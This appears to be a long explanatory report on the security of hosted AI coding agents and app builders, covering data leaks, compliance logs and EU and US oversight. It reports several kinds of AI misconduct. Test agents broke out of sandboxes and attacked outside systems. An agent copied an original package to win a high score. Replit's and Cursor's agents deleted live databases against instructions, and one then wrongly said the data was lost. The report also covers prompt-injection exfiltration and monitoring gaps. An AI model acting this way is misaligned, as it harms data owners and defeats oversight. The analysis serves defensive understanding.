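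In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and the company found it after assembling more transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, but doesn't seem to have published its findings yet.

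Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed the set-up of the tests, but by September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still emphasizes that all four incidents came from the same partner's tests. The two explanations are compatible. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attacks, but once somebody had left it open, only the models' judgment could have stopped them, and it mostly failed to do so.

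Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Because the access was deliberate, the case is evidence about the model's behavior but doesn't test how well isolation holds.

### Why these tests don't measure failure in customer products

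The incidents are still relevant to customers. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure. Commercial services can also have a flaw in a shared component or a wrong network setting, and their staff can misjudge an alert.

But nobody can estimate from these tests how often a customer's sandbox fails. The models were told to attack software and ran without many of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an unreleased OpenAI model trained to be persistent carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. An agent correcting a late-charge rule has much less reason to try to escape its sandbox.

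OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions from its ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about how often a model will try to break out, but it isn't evidence of how well the sandbox holds when a model does try or when an outside attacker takes control of the agent.

Customers' sandboxes may also be at greater risk in some ways, because they often hold real business data and they process files from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. The evidence shows that provider isolation can fail, but not whether it fails once in a thousand sessions or once in a hundred million.

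### Harm that isolation doesn't address

**Damage inside the permitted area.** An agent allowed to change the invoice database can ruin it without leaving the sandbox. Customers can reduce this risk by issuing keys with narrower permissions and by limiting access to files. For example, Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only or prevent the agent from deleting files in it. Backups help customers recover from damage that these limits don't prevent.

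Wrong results can look right. OpenAI's investigation found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score. A customer who only tried the program would also have been satisfied. The 20-day charge is a more innocent example. In both cases, someone has to check the work itself to find the problem.

**Misuse of legitimate access.** Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. The new automatic check in Managed Agents has a related weakness, because it treats messages from the customer's application as the customer's own wishes. If an accounting firm passes its clients' messages straight to the agent, a client could get the check to let through something the firm wouldn't allow. Anthropic advises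 such firms to require approval for sensitive tools.

Pluto Security points out that some tools also run in the customer's own application. The sandbox doesn't protect that application from a harmful request, so the customer's programmers have to check what the agent sends.

### The same agent on a laptop

Local sandboxes have failed too. In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published a series about escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that programs outside the sandbox may trust what the agent writes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) notes that the agent never had to leave the sandbox. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers got Claude Cowork to reach Mac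 files outside its barrier, a problem Anthropic has only partly fixed.

A hosted sandbox keeps the agent away from these files and programs while it works, but the code usually ends up on developers' own computers afterward. A colleague who downloads the billing branch to review it puts the agent's files on a laptop, where a trusted program might run them. Anthropic has fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. One of them could be triggered just by opening a repository to review a pull request. Careful reviewers may therefore need their own sandbox.

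| Failure | Hosted sandbox | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads unrelated private files | Only if the customer uploads or connects them | Possible if the local barrier has a gap |
| Data leaves through an approved address | Possible | Possible |
| A trusted program runs a harmful file | Possible after somebody downloads the work | Possible while the agent is still working |
| Someone finds a flaw in the barrier | Could expose many customers until the provider fixes it | Exposes each machine until its owner updates it |

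The last row is the main safety argument against hosting. An attacker who finds a flaw before the provider does may be able to use it against every customer, though the provider can also fix it for all of them in an afternoon. None of the incidents above involved one customer's agent reaching another customer's data, and OpenAI says the July attacks didn't affect its customers' data. A hosted sandbox with limited networking is probably still safer than a laptop full of passwords, but one with open internet access may not be safer than a strict local sandbox.

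### What would settle the question

Providers could publish the number of incidents per session for each type of hosting, and outsiders could check the count. An incident might be any case in which code or data crossed a boundary the customer had set, whether or not it did harm. Sessions with open internet access would need a separate count because they have no network limit for an agent to breach.

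The rate of bad runs depends heavily on which sessions are counted. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth incident, the total was seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which such an attack was unlikely. A provider could make its product look very safe by counting short sessions that never used the network.

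Measuring rare failures also requires large samples. If a provider found no incidents in a million sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per million. If laptops had ten incidents and hosted sandboxes had five, in a million sessions each, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they had 100 and 50 incidents in ten million sessions each, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

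Even then, the comparison might be unfair to hosting. Providers can record all the traffic leaving their own sandboxes, but they usually can't do this on a customer's laptop, so they would miss more local incidents. Customers may also give riskier jobs to one type of sandbox. Researchers could reduce both problems by recruiting companies that agree to the same monitoring everywhere and randomly assigning similar jobs to hosted or local sandboxes.

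METR (2026) grades known incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people, but a list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside investigators to be able to search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred.

Outsiders should choose which sessions to examine, not just review the ones a provider hands over. Anthropic seems to have searched in good faith and still overlooked an incident for weeks. Customers would have to consent, but a random sample of consenting companies would be much more informative than another list of incidents that someone happened to notice.

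## Who checks applications that a provider both writes and hosts?

Even a sandbox that works perfectly doesn't stop the agent inside it from building an application that shows every client's messages to strangers. The owner of an application on Lovable, Replit or Base44 often can't read code, so there may be nobody outside the provider who could notice the problem before the application goes live.

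At a company with its own programmers, one person might write a billing program, another review it, and a third put it on a server and decide who can connect to it. With an app builder, the provider both writes and hosts the program. It may also scan the program for security problems, and it chooses the default sharing option for publishing. The owner gives the final approval, but usually after only trying the application out.

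Trying out the application can reveal the 20-day mistake, but it's a poor way to check who can read which records, because an application with no access rules can look the same in normal use as one that has them.

### What a stranger receives

Many Lovable applications keep their data in Supabase. The visitor's browser requests records directly from the database, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's source code. The key identifies only the application, so when visitors sign in, their browsers also send proof of who they are. Row-level security rules in the database determine which rows each visitor can read or change.

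Suppose two clients have sent messages through the billing application, and the rule is that clients can read only their own. A stranger copies the key and, without signing in, asks the database for all messages:

| User | Message | Stranger, no rule | Stranger, with the rule | Anna, signed in, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Why did you charge me a late fee?" | Receives it | Receives nothing | Receives it |
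| Ben | "Here is my new bank account number." | Receives it | Receives nothing | Receives nothing |

Without the rule, Anna would probably still see only her own message, because the page requests only hers from the database. The owner would see nothing wrong either. But the stranger can bypass the page and send the database any request the key allows. If there is no rule about changes, the stranger might also be able to mark an invoice as paid.

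A rule can also be too broad. If it lets any signed-in user read all messages, a stranger only has to create an account to read them. A scanner that only checks whether each table has a rule would miss this. According to a summary on Plushcap, Superblocks, which sells a competing product, made a similar criticism of the scan that Lovable introduced in 2025, saying it didn't confirm that the rules worked.

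### The Crissy Field study

Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, looked for this kind of problem together with the newspaper Handelsblatt, which published the story on November 3, 2026. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the main results. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and in 7,403 of those the records included email addresses.

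Most websites are supposed to show strangers some data, such as a shop's products or a restaurant's menu, so the 71% isn't a leak rate. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but some were public contact addresses or test data, so Crissy Field doesn't treat the 7,403 as confirmed leaks either.

That figure could also be too low, because a table of passport numbers with no email addresses wouldn't count towards it, and the researchers counted only what they retrieved, without downloading whole databases. Some of what they found was almost certainly private, including 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers and more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

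Crissy Field says its sample doesn't represent all Lovable applications. An internal tool that no public page links to would probably never appear in a web archive. Crissy Field also sells security reviews. It hasn't published the exact errors, to avoid giving thieves instructions, which is sensible but makes the results harder for others to check.

### RedAccess and the default settings

In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess reported a simpler problem. People had published whole applications where anyone could open them. Press reports gave different numbers. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data.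 Other coverage put the last group at close to 2,000.

These figures are consistent if the 5,000 are applications that seemed to belong to companies, whether or not they exposed anything private. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* also describes the 5,000 as built for corporate purposes.

| What RedAccess counted | Number | Share of all assets |
|---|---|---|
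| Publicly accessible assets | About 380,000 | 100% |
| Appeared to belong to companies | About 5,000 | 1.3% |
| Of those, appeared to expose private data | About 2,000 | 0.5% |

So most of the 380,000 are ordinary public web pages and applications. The 2,000 are more worrying, though that count depends on RedAccess's judgement of what was private. Axios checked several cases itself and found complete customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier and internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

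RedAccess partly blamed the default settings, because some of the tools made applications public unless the owner changed the setting. A later study, *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), examines the app builder of the same name from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). It reports that the security company Claroc checked 37,571 published applications in November and could open 35,578 of them (94.7%) without logging in. When an owner published an application from Claroc's paid account, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected.

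Most of the open applications were harmless, such as games and calculators. Claroc estimated from a sample that 650 to 800 contained private data. It also found 24 applications by employees of SpaceXSI and its sister company X, including a sales map with 594 customer accounts. If the provider's employees can publish internal documents by mistake, it seems unreasonable to expect a shop owner to do better.

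These numbers don't show how much of the exposure the default caused, because many people who publish a game want everyone to play it. A provider could easily find out by preselecting "Invited users" for a random half of new applications and comparing how many private applications in each half end up open.

### CVE-2025-48757 and the argument over responsibility

The dispute about who should prevent these faults goes back to at least March 2025, when Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, tested 1,645 Lovable applications. He found that 170 of them, about one in ten, leaked user data. Replit competes with Lovable, but according to the website anintent, an engineer at Palantir reproduced the problem with 15 lines of code. In under an hour, he retrieved home addresses and debt balances from several applications.

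The fault is CVE-2025-48757 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. The entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes access rules so weak that strangers could read or change the databases of sites built with Lovable. The fault has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

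Lovable has a point, because only the owner knows which records are meant to be public. A list of names and phone numbers could be a club's public directory or a clinic's patient list, and the provider can't reliably tell which from the database. But an owner who has accepted responsibility in a contract, and who knows that patients' details must stay private, may still not know that this requires a rule in the database, or be able to tell whether the rule is correct.

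A fairer division of responsibility would have the owner say in ordinary language who should see what, and the provider make sure the application enforces it. The provider's AI already writes the access rules, and the provider could test them before publication by creating two trial accounts and checking whether one can read the other's messages. Owners would still be responsible for wrong instructions, but not for a database rule they didn't know about.

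The argument came up again in February 2026 over a Lovable application that exposed about 18,000 users, including students. Khan, a researcher, said that Lovable should be responsible for applications it generates and promotes, and that it had closed the first report without acting. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* reports that Lovable's head of security replied that the company acted within minutes of receiving a proper report on February 26. He added that owners must act on the warnings from the scan before publication, and that Lovable didn't host the database.

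A provider that writes and hosts an application doesn't always control all of it. For example, Lovable's AI may write an application that keeps its data in the owner's own Supabase account. The owner then depends on two companies, each of which can truthfully say that it doesn't control the whole application.

Some faults are clearly the platform's. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could use a Base44 application's ID, which wasn't secret, to create a working account on it, even if the application was private. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), a flaw in Lovable's own systems exposed source code, chat histories and customer records from thousands of projects. That account is an AI-generated summary, and Lovable denied a data breach. If the summary is right, customers' chats with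 the agent could have been exposed even if the access rules in their own applications were sound.

| Fault | Example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A private application is open to everyone | Internal tools that RedAccess found | The owner, by changing a setting; the provider can choose a safer default |
| An application's access rules are missing or too broad | The databases behind CVE-2025-48757 | The owner, probably with help from the provider's AI or a programmer |
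| The platform has a fault | Base44's login system in 2025 | Only the provider |

The owner may have to deal with the consequences in all three cases. Cornelißen notes that if strangers could read personal data, EU law may require a report within 72 hours of someone discovering the exposure.

### What the providers say they do

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether their applications are public and can change this with one click. Base44 said that a public application is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page is, and that the owners of two of the reported applications had deliberately made them public. These replies are reasonable for games and menus, but a cabinet supplier is unlikely to have wanted strangers to read its customers' conversations.

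Base44 and Lovable also complained that RedAccess had withheld the web addresses they needed to investigate. Masad said that Replit had less than 24 hours' notice. Short notice is a fair complaint, but the missing addresses are a weaker excuse, because each provider knows which applications it hosts and could have searched its customers' public pages itself.

The providers have also added automatic checks. Lovable runs a quick scan whenever somebody publishes an application. Cornelißen reports that this scan looks for missing access rules. A more thorough scan runs only if the owner starts it. Lovable says its scans can't guarantee complete security. Masad pointed to two new products, Security Agent and Auto-Protect, according to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data*.

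A warning helps only if the owner understands and acts on it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and many of them had more technical knowledge than a shop owner who sees a warning about row-level security. Lovable could usefully count how many owners publish despite a serious warning, which Crissy Field couldn't do because only the owner sees the warning. A scan could also block publication until the owner fixed the problem or confirmed, in plain words, that strangers should be able to read the records.

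### Fixing thousands of applications at once

The best argument for a single host is that it can repair every application at once, as it can every sandbox. Wiz, which reported the fault in Base44's login system, says Base44 fixed it within 24 hours. If thousands of small businesses had each run their own copy of the login system, many would have taken months to install the fix, and some would never have installed it.

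This works best when the fault is in a part that all the applications share. Access rules are harder to fix because the right rule differs between applications. If Supabase blocked strangers from every database, it would stop many leaks, but customers could no longer see shops' product lists or restaurants' menus. This may be why Supabase tightened only the defaults. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, new tables have not opened to outside requests automatically since October 30, 2026, but existing tables keep their current access. Owners who built their applications earlier still have to find and close the gaps themselves.

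A host could suspend the worst cases until their owners fix them. This seems right for an application that shows passport numbers to anyone, even if the business can't use it for a day. Hosts already remove some applications for other reasons. Lovable, for example, told Axios in May that it had started taking down phishing sites, which imitate well-known companies to trick people into giving away their details.

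But suspending the website may not stop the leak. If the data is in the owner's own Supabase account, a stranger who has saved the key can keep sending requests to the database after the page is gone. Lovable would need the owner or Supabase to close the database. A company that hosts both the website and the database can close them together, which is an advantage of the more tightly controlled platforms.

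When many applications share one host, a single fault can also affect a huge number of people. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction via Over-Fetching* (July 2026) described a flaw in Adalo, a service for building applications without programming. Any signed-in user could retrieve the full user records of any application on the platform, whatever settings its developer had chosen. The flaw put more than a million applications at risk, and their developers could not prevent or fix it.

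An AI can repeat the same mistake in many applications. Crissy Field found the same access errors across many Lovable projects, presumably because the same AI wrote them all. A thief who learns to exploit the errors in one project can try the same method on thousands of others. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have been doing this for at least a year.

### Faults that outsiders can't find

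Nearly all of these exposures came to light because outsiders could see them from the public web. Escape's *Methodology* says the security company worked out how to recognize a Lovable site, found examples through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and gathered more from Reddit posts. This produced more than 4,000 Lovable applications but only about 159 from Base44. This method can't find an application that nobody has linked to or mentioned.

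Testing from outside also can't find most faults in code that runs on the server. A researcher could discover that the message table is open, but not that a nightly job charges clients after 20 days. An outsider without an account would also miss a fault that lets one signed-in client read another's invoices, and creating an account to test for it could break the law if the owner hasn't agreed.

Researchers have reported more leaks from Lovable than from Base44, but this doesn't show that Lovable is less safe. Lovable applications that use Supabase let the browser query the database directly, so outsiders can easily test the access rules. If another platform handled the same requests in server code that outsiders couldn't read, it might have just as many mistakes but appear in far fewer studies.

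No outside scan would have detected Replit's best-known accident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then wrote that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Masad apologized, and Replit said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

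People learned about the deletion because Lemkin described it publicly as it happened. An owner with fewer followers might have told only Replit's support staff, and an owner who couldn't read code might have blamed themselves. There is no public count of such accidents.

Tools other than app builders also carry this risk. In spring 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups stored with it. Security Boulevard reports that this took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Wherever an agent runs, owners need at least one backup that it can't delete.

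### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether AI-built applications leak more often than those that programmers build in the usual way. People left databases open long before coding agents existed. The closest thing to a comparison is a September 2026 study by the security company UpGuard, which checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases (about 5%) that it could read without logging in. More than half held personal data.

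Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard blames the exposed Supabase databases on applications designed by coding agents. UpGuard may be right, but the number of exposed databases isn't enough to establish this. If agents had built 60% of the exposed applications and also 60% of all the applications UpGuard checked, their applications would be exposed at the same rate as the rest. If they had built only 20% of all those checked, their applications would be exposed at six times the rate of the rest.

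UpGuard's 5% and Crissy Field's 71% also can't be compared with each other. UpGuard asked each database for a table called "users", so it would have missed private data under any other name. Crissy Field counted any record that a site sent to a visitor, including public ones. In May, Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. These figures probably differ more because of the methods used than because of the applications tested.

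A fair study would recruit small businesses that use similar applications for similar purposes, some built with an app builder and some by a programmer. With the owners' permission, researchers would run the same tests on every application, including an attempt to read one client's records from another client's account. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 10% leak rate from a 5% one, they would need about 430 applications of each kind.

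The researchers should also ask what each business would have used without an app builder. Few owners of a small billing application would have hired one programmer to write it and another to review the code. If the alternative was a spreadsheet that anyone with the link could open, even an application with some faults might have made the clients' data safer.

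## What can customers, auditors and regulators see?

Outsiders found most of the leaks from app builders because the data was on the public web. If hosted code sends a payment to the wrong client, it usually leaves no evidence on the web. Explaining the payment requires records of what the agent and its code did, and the provider often holds the only full copy.

### Isolation also keeps security software out

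Many companies install endpoint detection software on their employees' computers, which monitors programs, files and network connections and can stop suspicious activity as it happens. Security teams at companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. Anthropic acknowledged that the cause was its own decision to isolate the agent in a virtual machine. The security software can detect that the virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it.

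Anthropic responded in May 2026 by letting administrators fetch event logs afterwards, which it admitted was not the same as live monitoring. If a hidden instruction made the billing agent start copying the client list to a stranger at 2 pm, live monitoring software might block the connection within seconds. If somebody fetched the log that evening, the stranger would already have the list, though the log could show which clients to warn.

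Cowork can now stream events to a customer's own systems as they happen, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that nothing is sent until an administrator sets a destination. In current desktop versions, the stream also leaves out prompts, responses and the agent's commands unless the administrator turns them on, according to Anthropic's training course for administrators. The stream comes from Anthropic's software, so it is less independent than a security program the customer chose and installed.

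The course also mentions inference hooks, which send each prompt to a server that the customer controls and that can block the prompt before Claude answers. A hook could stop an employee from giving Claude the client list, but it wouldn't show what code in the sandbox did with a list the code already had.

Live monitoring isn't enough by itself either. OpenAI says ordinary security logs can show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. When security software at OpenAI flags something odd that Codex did, an AI system looks up the original request, the approvals and the results in the Codex logs, then passes its analysis to the security team. A customer investigating a wrong payment would also want records of both what happened and why.

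### What Anthropic's Compliance API covers

Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company's own software fetch records of how its employees use Claude. It originally covered chats but not Cowork. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a beta for Enterprise customers that added Cowork, as well as Claude Code on employees' own machines, but not Claude Code on the web (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*).

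By late October, Anthropic called the coverage of Cowork and Claude Code stable, but in mid-November its *Retrieve session transcripts* still excluded Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud. A compliance team can therefore fetch the transcript when a programmer runs Claude Code on a laptop, but not when the programmer runs the same job on Anthropic's machines. The programmer can still read the cloud session on Anthropic's site, so the team would have to get it from the person whose work it is checking.

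Developers who build on Claude get even less from the Compliance API. It lists administrative events, such as the creation of a key, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says it contains no prompts or responses from the developer platform. Managed Agents customers have to fetch each session's event history instead.

The transcripts also omit the model's private reasoning, Anthropic's standing instructions to it, and images. By default, they include at most 10,000 bytes (a few pages of text) of each command and each piece of output, though customers can ask for about a hundred times more. For sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic rebuilds the transcript from the requests that reached its servers. If a program changed 200 invoices and sent back only the word "done", the transcript would show the command and that word.

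Anthropic can also withhold content. The transcript may mark a missing message as "not captured", but Anthropic says it also uses this label for content that its data policies keep out of the interface. An investigator therefore can't tell from the label whether Anthropic has a copy.

Anthropic's servers already store chats, but transcripts from employees' machines and the feed of administrative events start only when the company enables the interface. If it does so after an incident, the earlier transcripts and events are lost. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, if an administrator turns the interface off in Anthropic's developer console, the feed records who did it and when, so an auditor would at least know that there was a gap.

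### How OpenAI's and GitHub's records compare

OpenAI offers its Enterprise and Edu customers a log that can be added to but not changed. OpenAI's *Governance* says the records for Codex include the prompt, the response, the user, the time and the model. They don't cover Codex when somebody signs in with a developer's key. OpenAI keeps the log for only 30 days, so a company that learns of a wrong payment six weeks later can't get the records unless it already downloaded them.

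Customers also cannot use these records to block Codex cloud in real time, only to observe it, according to *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, a guide from Speakeasy, whose software imports the records.

GitHub's newer system, as described, is better in this respect. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls, including those from agents running on GitHub's machines. Once a record reaches the customer's server, GitHub can't change or delete that copy. A customer who hasn't set up the stream can fetch only the last 48 hours of records. The feature is limited to large customers that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally.

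GitHub keeps a separate log of agents' actions for 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* says that each entry includes the name of the person who started the agent and the session's number, if there was one. The log could show that an agent opened a pull request on February 9, but the company would need the session content to learn whether anyone had asked for a 20-day deadline.

| | Anthropic's Compliance API | OpenAI's compliance logs | GitHub's Copilot records |
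|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding sessions on the provider's machines** | Not Claude Code on the web | Codex cloud, when the user signs in through ChatGPT | Yes |
| **Prompts and responses** | Yes, for the sessions it covers | Yes | Yes, in the session records |
| **Delivery** | The customer fetches them | The customer fetches them | Stream, or fetched by the customer |
| **How long the provider makes them available** | Six years by default for sessions on employees' machines; cloud Cowork sessions have no default limit | 30 days | 48 hours for session content; 180 days for the log of actions |

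All three companies reserve the fullest records for business customers. The owner of a small billing application is the least likely to have any of these records, and probably can't read the code either.

### A record that the customer can delete

A provider might withhold evidence, but customers can also destroy it. Anthropic's *Session operations* says that deleting a Managed Agents session permanently removes its record, events, sandbox and any files it produced. Files that the customer uploaded separately survive, as do the agent's settings and memory.

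There are good reasons to let a company delete its sessions. A session may contain clients' bank details, which privacy law may require the company to erase. But a company that has overcharged its clients could also delete the session in which somebody told the agent to set the deadline to 20 days. An auditor who later asked Anthropic for that session would probably learn nothing about why the deadline changed.

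Archiving a session keeps its history and stops anyone from adding to it, so it is a better choice for old work than deleting it. But the customer still decides which to do. A stricter company would copy every session to a store that the people running the agent can't alter, and would keep its own list of session numbers. If its application started 212 sessions in March and the archive holds 211, the auditor can ask about the missing one. Customers of OpenAI's Agents API should take the same precautions, since OpenAI also lets them delete sessions.

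Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that tells eligible customers when an Anthropic employee has looked at their prompts or responses. Each entry gives the employee's department and reason for looking, but not their name. In a beta version, each entry also goes into a transparency log that is hard to alter and that the customer can check without relying on Anthropic's servers.

This service doesn't cover Cowork. It also seems to exclude hosted Managed Agents, because its rules exclude services that store a customer's sessions. A similar log for session records would help auditors spot later changes to them.

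### Tracing one wrong payment

Suppose the company decides to refund some late charges and gives the job to an agent on Claude Managed Agents. The agent writes a short program in Anthropic's sandbox that matches each refund to a bank account by surname. Two clients are called Meyer, and the program picks the wrong one. The agent then requests permission to use the company's payment tool, an employee clicks "allow", and €1,840 goes to a client who was owed nothing.

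| Question | Where to look | Who holds it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ran? | The session's events, which should include the program and the command that started it | Anthropic, until the company deletes the session | Steps that the program took without printing anything |
| On whose instruction? | The message that started the job, and the login record of the company's application | Anthropic has the message; the company has the login record | The employee's name, if the application didn't save it |
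| With which data? | The output in the session, and a backup of the client database from that day | Anthropic has the output; the company or its database host has the backup | The old data, if nobody made a backup |
| Who approved it? | The "allow" event, and the application's record of who clicked | Anthropic has the event; the company has the click | Whether that person checked the account number |
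| Where did the money go? | The payment company's records | The payment company | Why the agent chose that account |

No single company can answer all five questions. Anthropic's event for the approval contains "allow" or "deny" and the number of the action it refers to. But the customer's own application sends that event, so that application has to record which employee clicked. If everyone shares one login, nobody may be able to find out who it was, much as nobody could tell Bashi AI's lead from his agents in GitHub's records.

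The data is the easiest part to lose. An investigator who read the program would see that it matched surnames and could suspect the cause. To prove it, they would run the program again on the client list as it was that day. If the second Meyer has since closed their account, the program might pick the right one from today's list.

If somebody had deleted the session, the company would still know where the money went and perhaps who clicked. It would probably have lost the program, because the agent had no reason to push a one-off script to a repository. The company would know the payment was wrong but could only guess how many other payments had the same fault.

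The search would be different if an application on Lovable or Base44 had sent the refund in a nightly job. No agent would have been working that night, so there would be no session to read. The investigator would need the server's logs and the version of the code that was live at the time. The record of the agent writing that code might be months old and would help explain only where the surname rule came from.

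### What an auditor can demand

An auditor normally sees only what the customer or the provider hands over. Most customers can't send their own auditor to a large AI company because their contracts don't give them that right. Instead, they get a report, such as a SOC 2 report, from an auditor the provider chose and paid.

EU banks, insurers and other financial firms have stronger rights to inspect their suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, sets out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier and take copies of important documents. The supplier must cooperate, and other contract terms must not block these rights in practice.

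A bank would probably need these terms if it used a hosted agent to decide which customers to charge, but might not if it used the agent to draft marketing emails. The bank makes this judgement first, although its regulator can disagree.

DORA also lets the parties agree on a different way to provide assurance when inspecting one customer's service could expose another's. Banks can share an audit or use the supplier's certificates and reports, but for important functions they can't rely on those documents alone indefinitely.

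EU supervisors can inspect some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 that the financial sector depends on most. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses either company's agents therefore relies mostly on the rights in its own contract.

### Auditing procedures and reading code

These rights don't necessarily let anyone see the line with the 20-day figure. Most audits of a supplier examine its procedures. The auditor might ask how the provider approves changes to its harness, then pick 25 of last year's 1,000 changes and check that each one has an approval and a passed test. This check is useful because a provider that can't find the approvals for five of the 25 has a serious problem.

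But suppose that ten of the 1,000 changes contained a harmful mistake. A random sample of 25 would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. If it did, the auditor would probably see a valid approval and move on. To find the mistake, somebody would have to read the code and know what it was supposed to do.

An audit of Base44's procedures could have correctly found that staff had planned the new limit of 5,000 records per request, tested it and announced it to customers. The billing program could still have skipped 1,200 invoices. A person who read the billing program and knew about the limit would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

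DORA lists source code reviews, where feasible, among the tests that a financial firm's testing program should include. A bank can easily review the billing program that an agent pushes to the bank's own repository. It will have a much harder time getting the code for the provider's harness or hosting platform, and DORA's contract rules don't clearly require a supplier to hand this over. Before signing a contract, the bank would be wise to settle whether the provider must share that code.

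A model consists of billions of numbers, so an auditor can't read through it to find a rule about late charges, as they could with code. They can only test how the model behaves or study its internal workings with methods that are still developing.

### The European Commission's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office has two main ways to find out what it needs. It can demand information from providers and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model.

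The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for an evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under a draft of the detailed rules, this access could include the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the infrastructure that hosts it, which is far more than any ordinary customer can get.

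The first test of these powers concerns the agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests by mid-October. Its first requests to leading providers asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

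In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. None had opened by December 6. The Commission said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

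The companies may have a good defense, because the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model that customers use but might have much less power over the experiments that revealed its most dangerous behavior.

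The European Commission's powers under the AI Act cover the model, and perhaps the systems around it, but they aren't meant for checking the programs the model writes for customers. A client who was charged ten days early couldn't use the Act to make the Commission read the billing code.

### Illinois and the Cyber Resilience Act

An Illinois law will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. It is similar to laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they handle severe risks. The Illinois auditors will therefore probably spend most of their time checking whether a company follows its own framework. This could still be valuable, for example if an auditor finds that a company broke a promise in its framework to isolate dangerous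 tests. But there are no audit reports yet, and these laws aren't about harms like a late charge.

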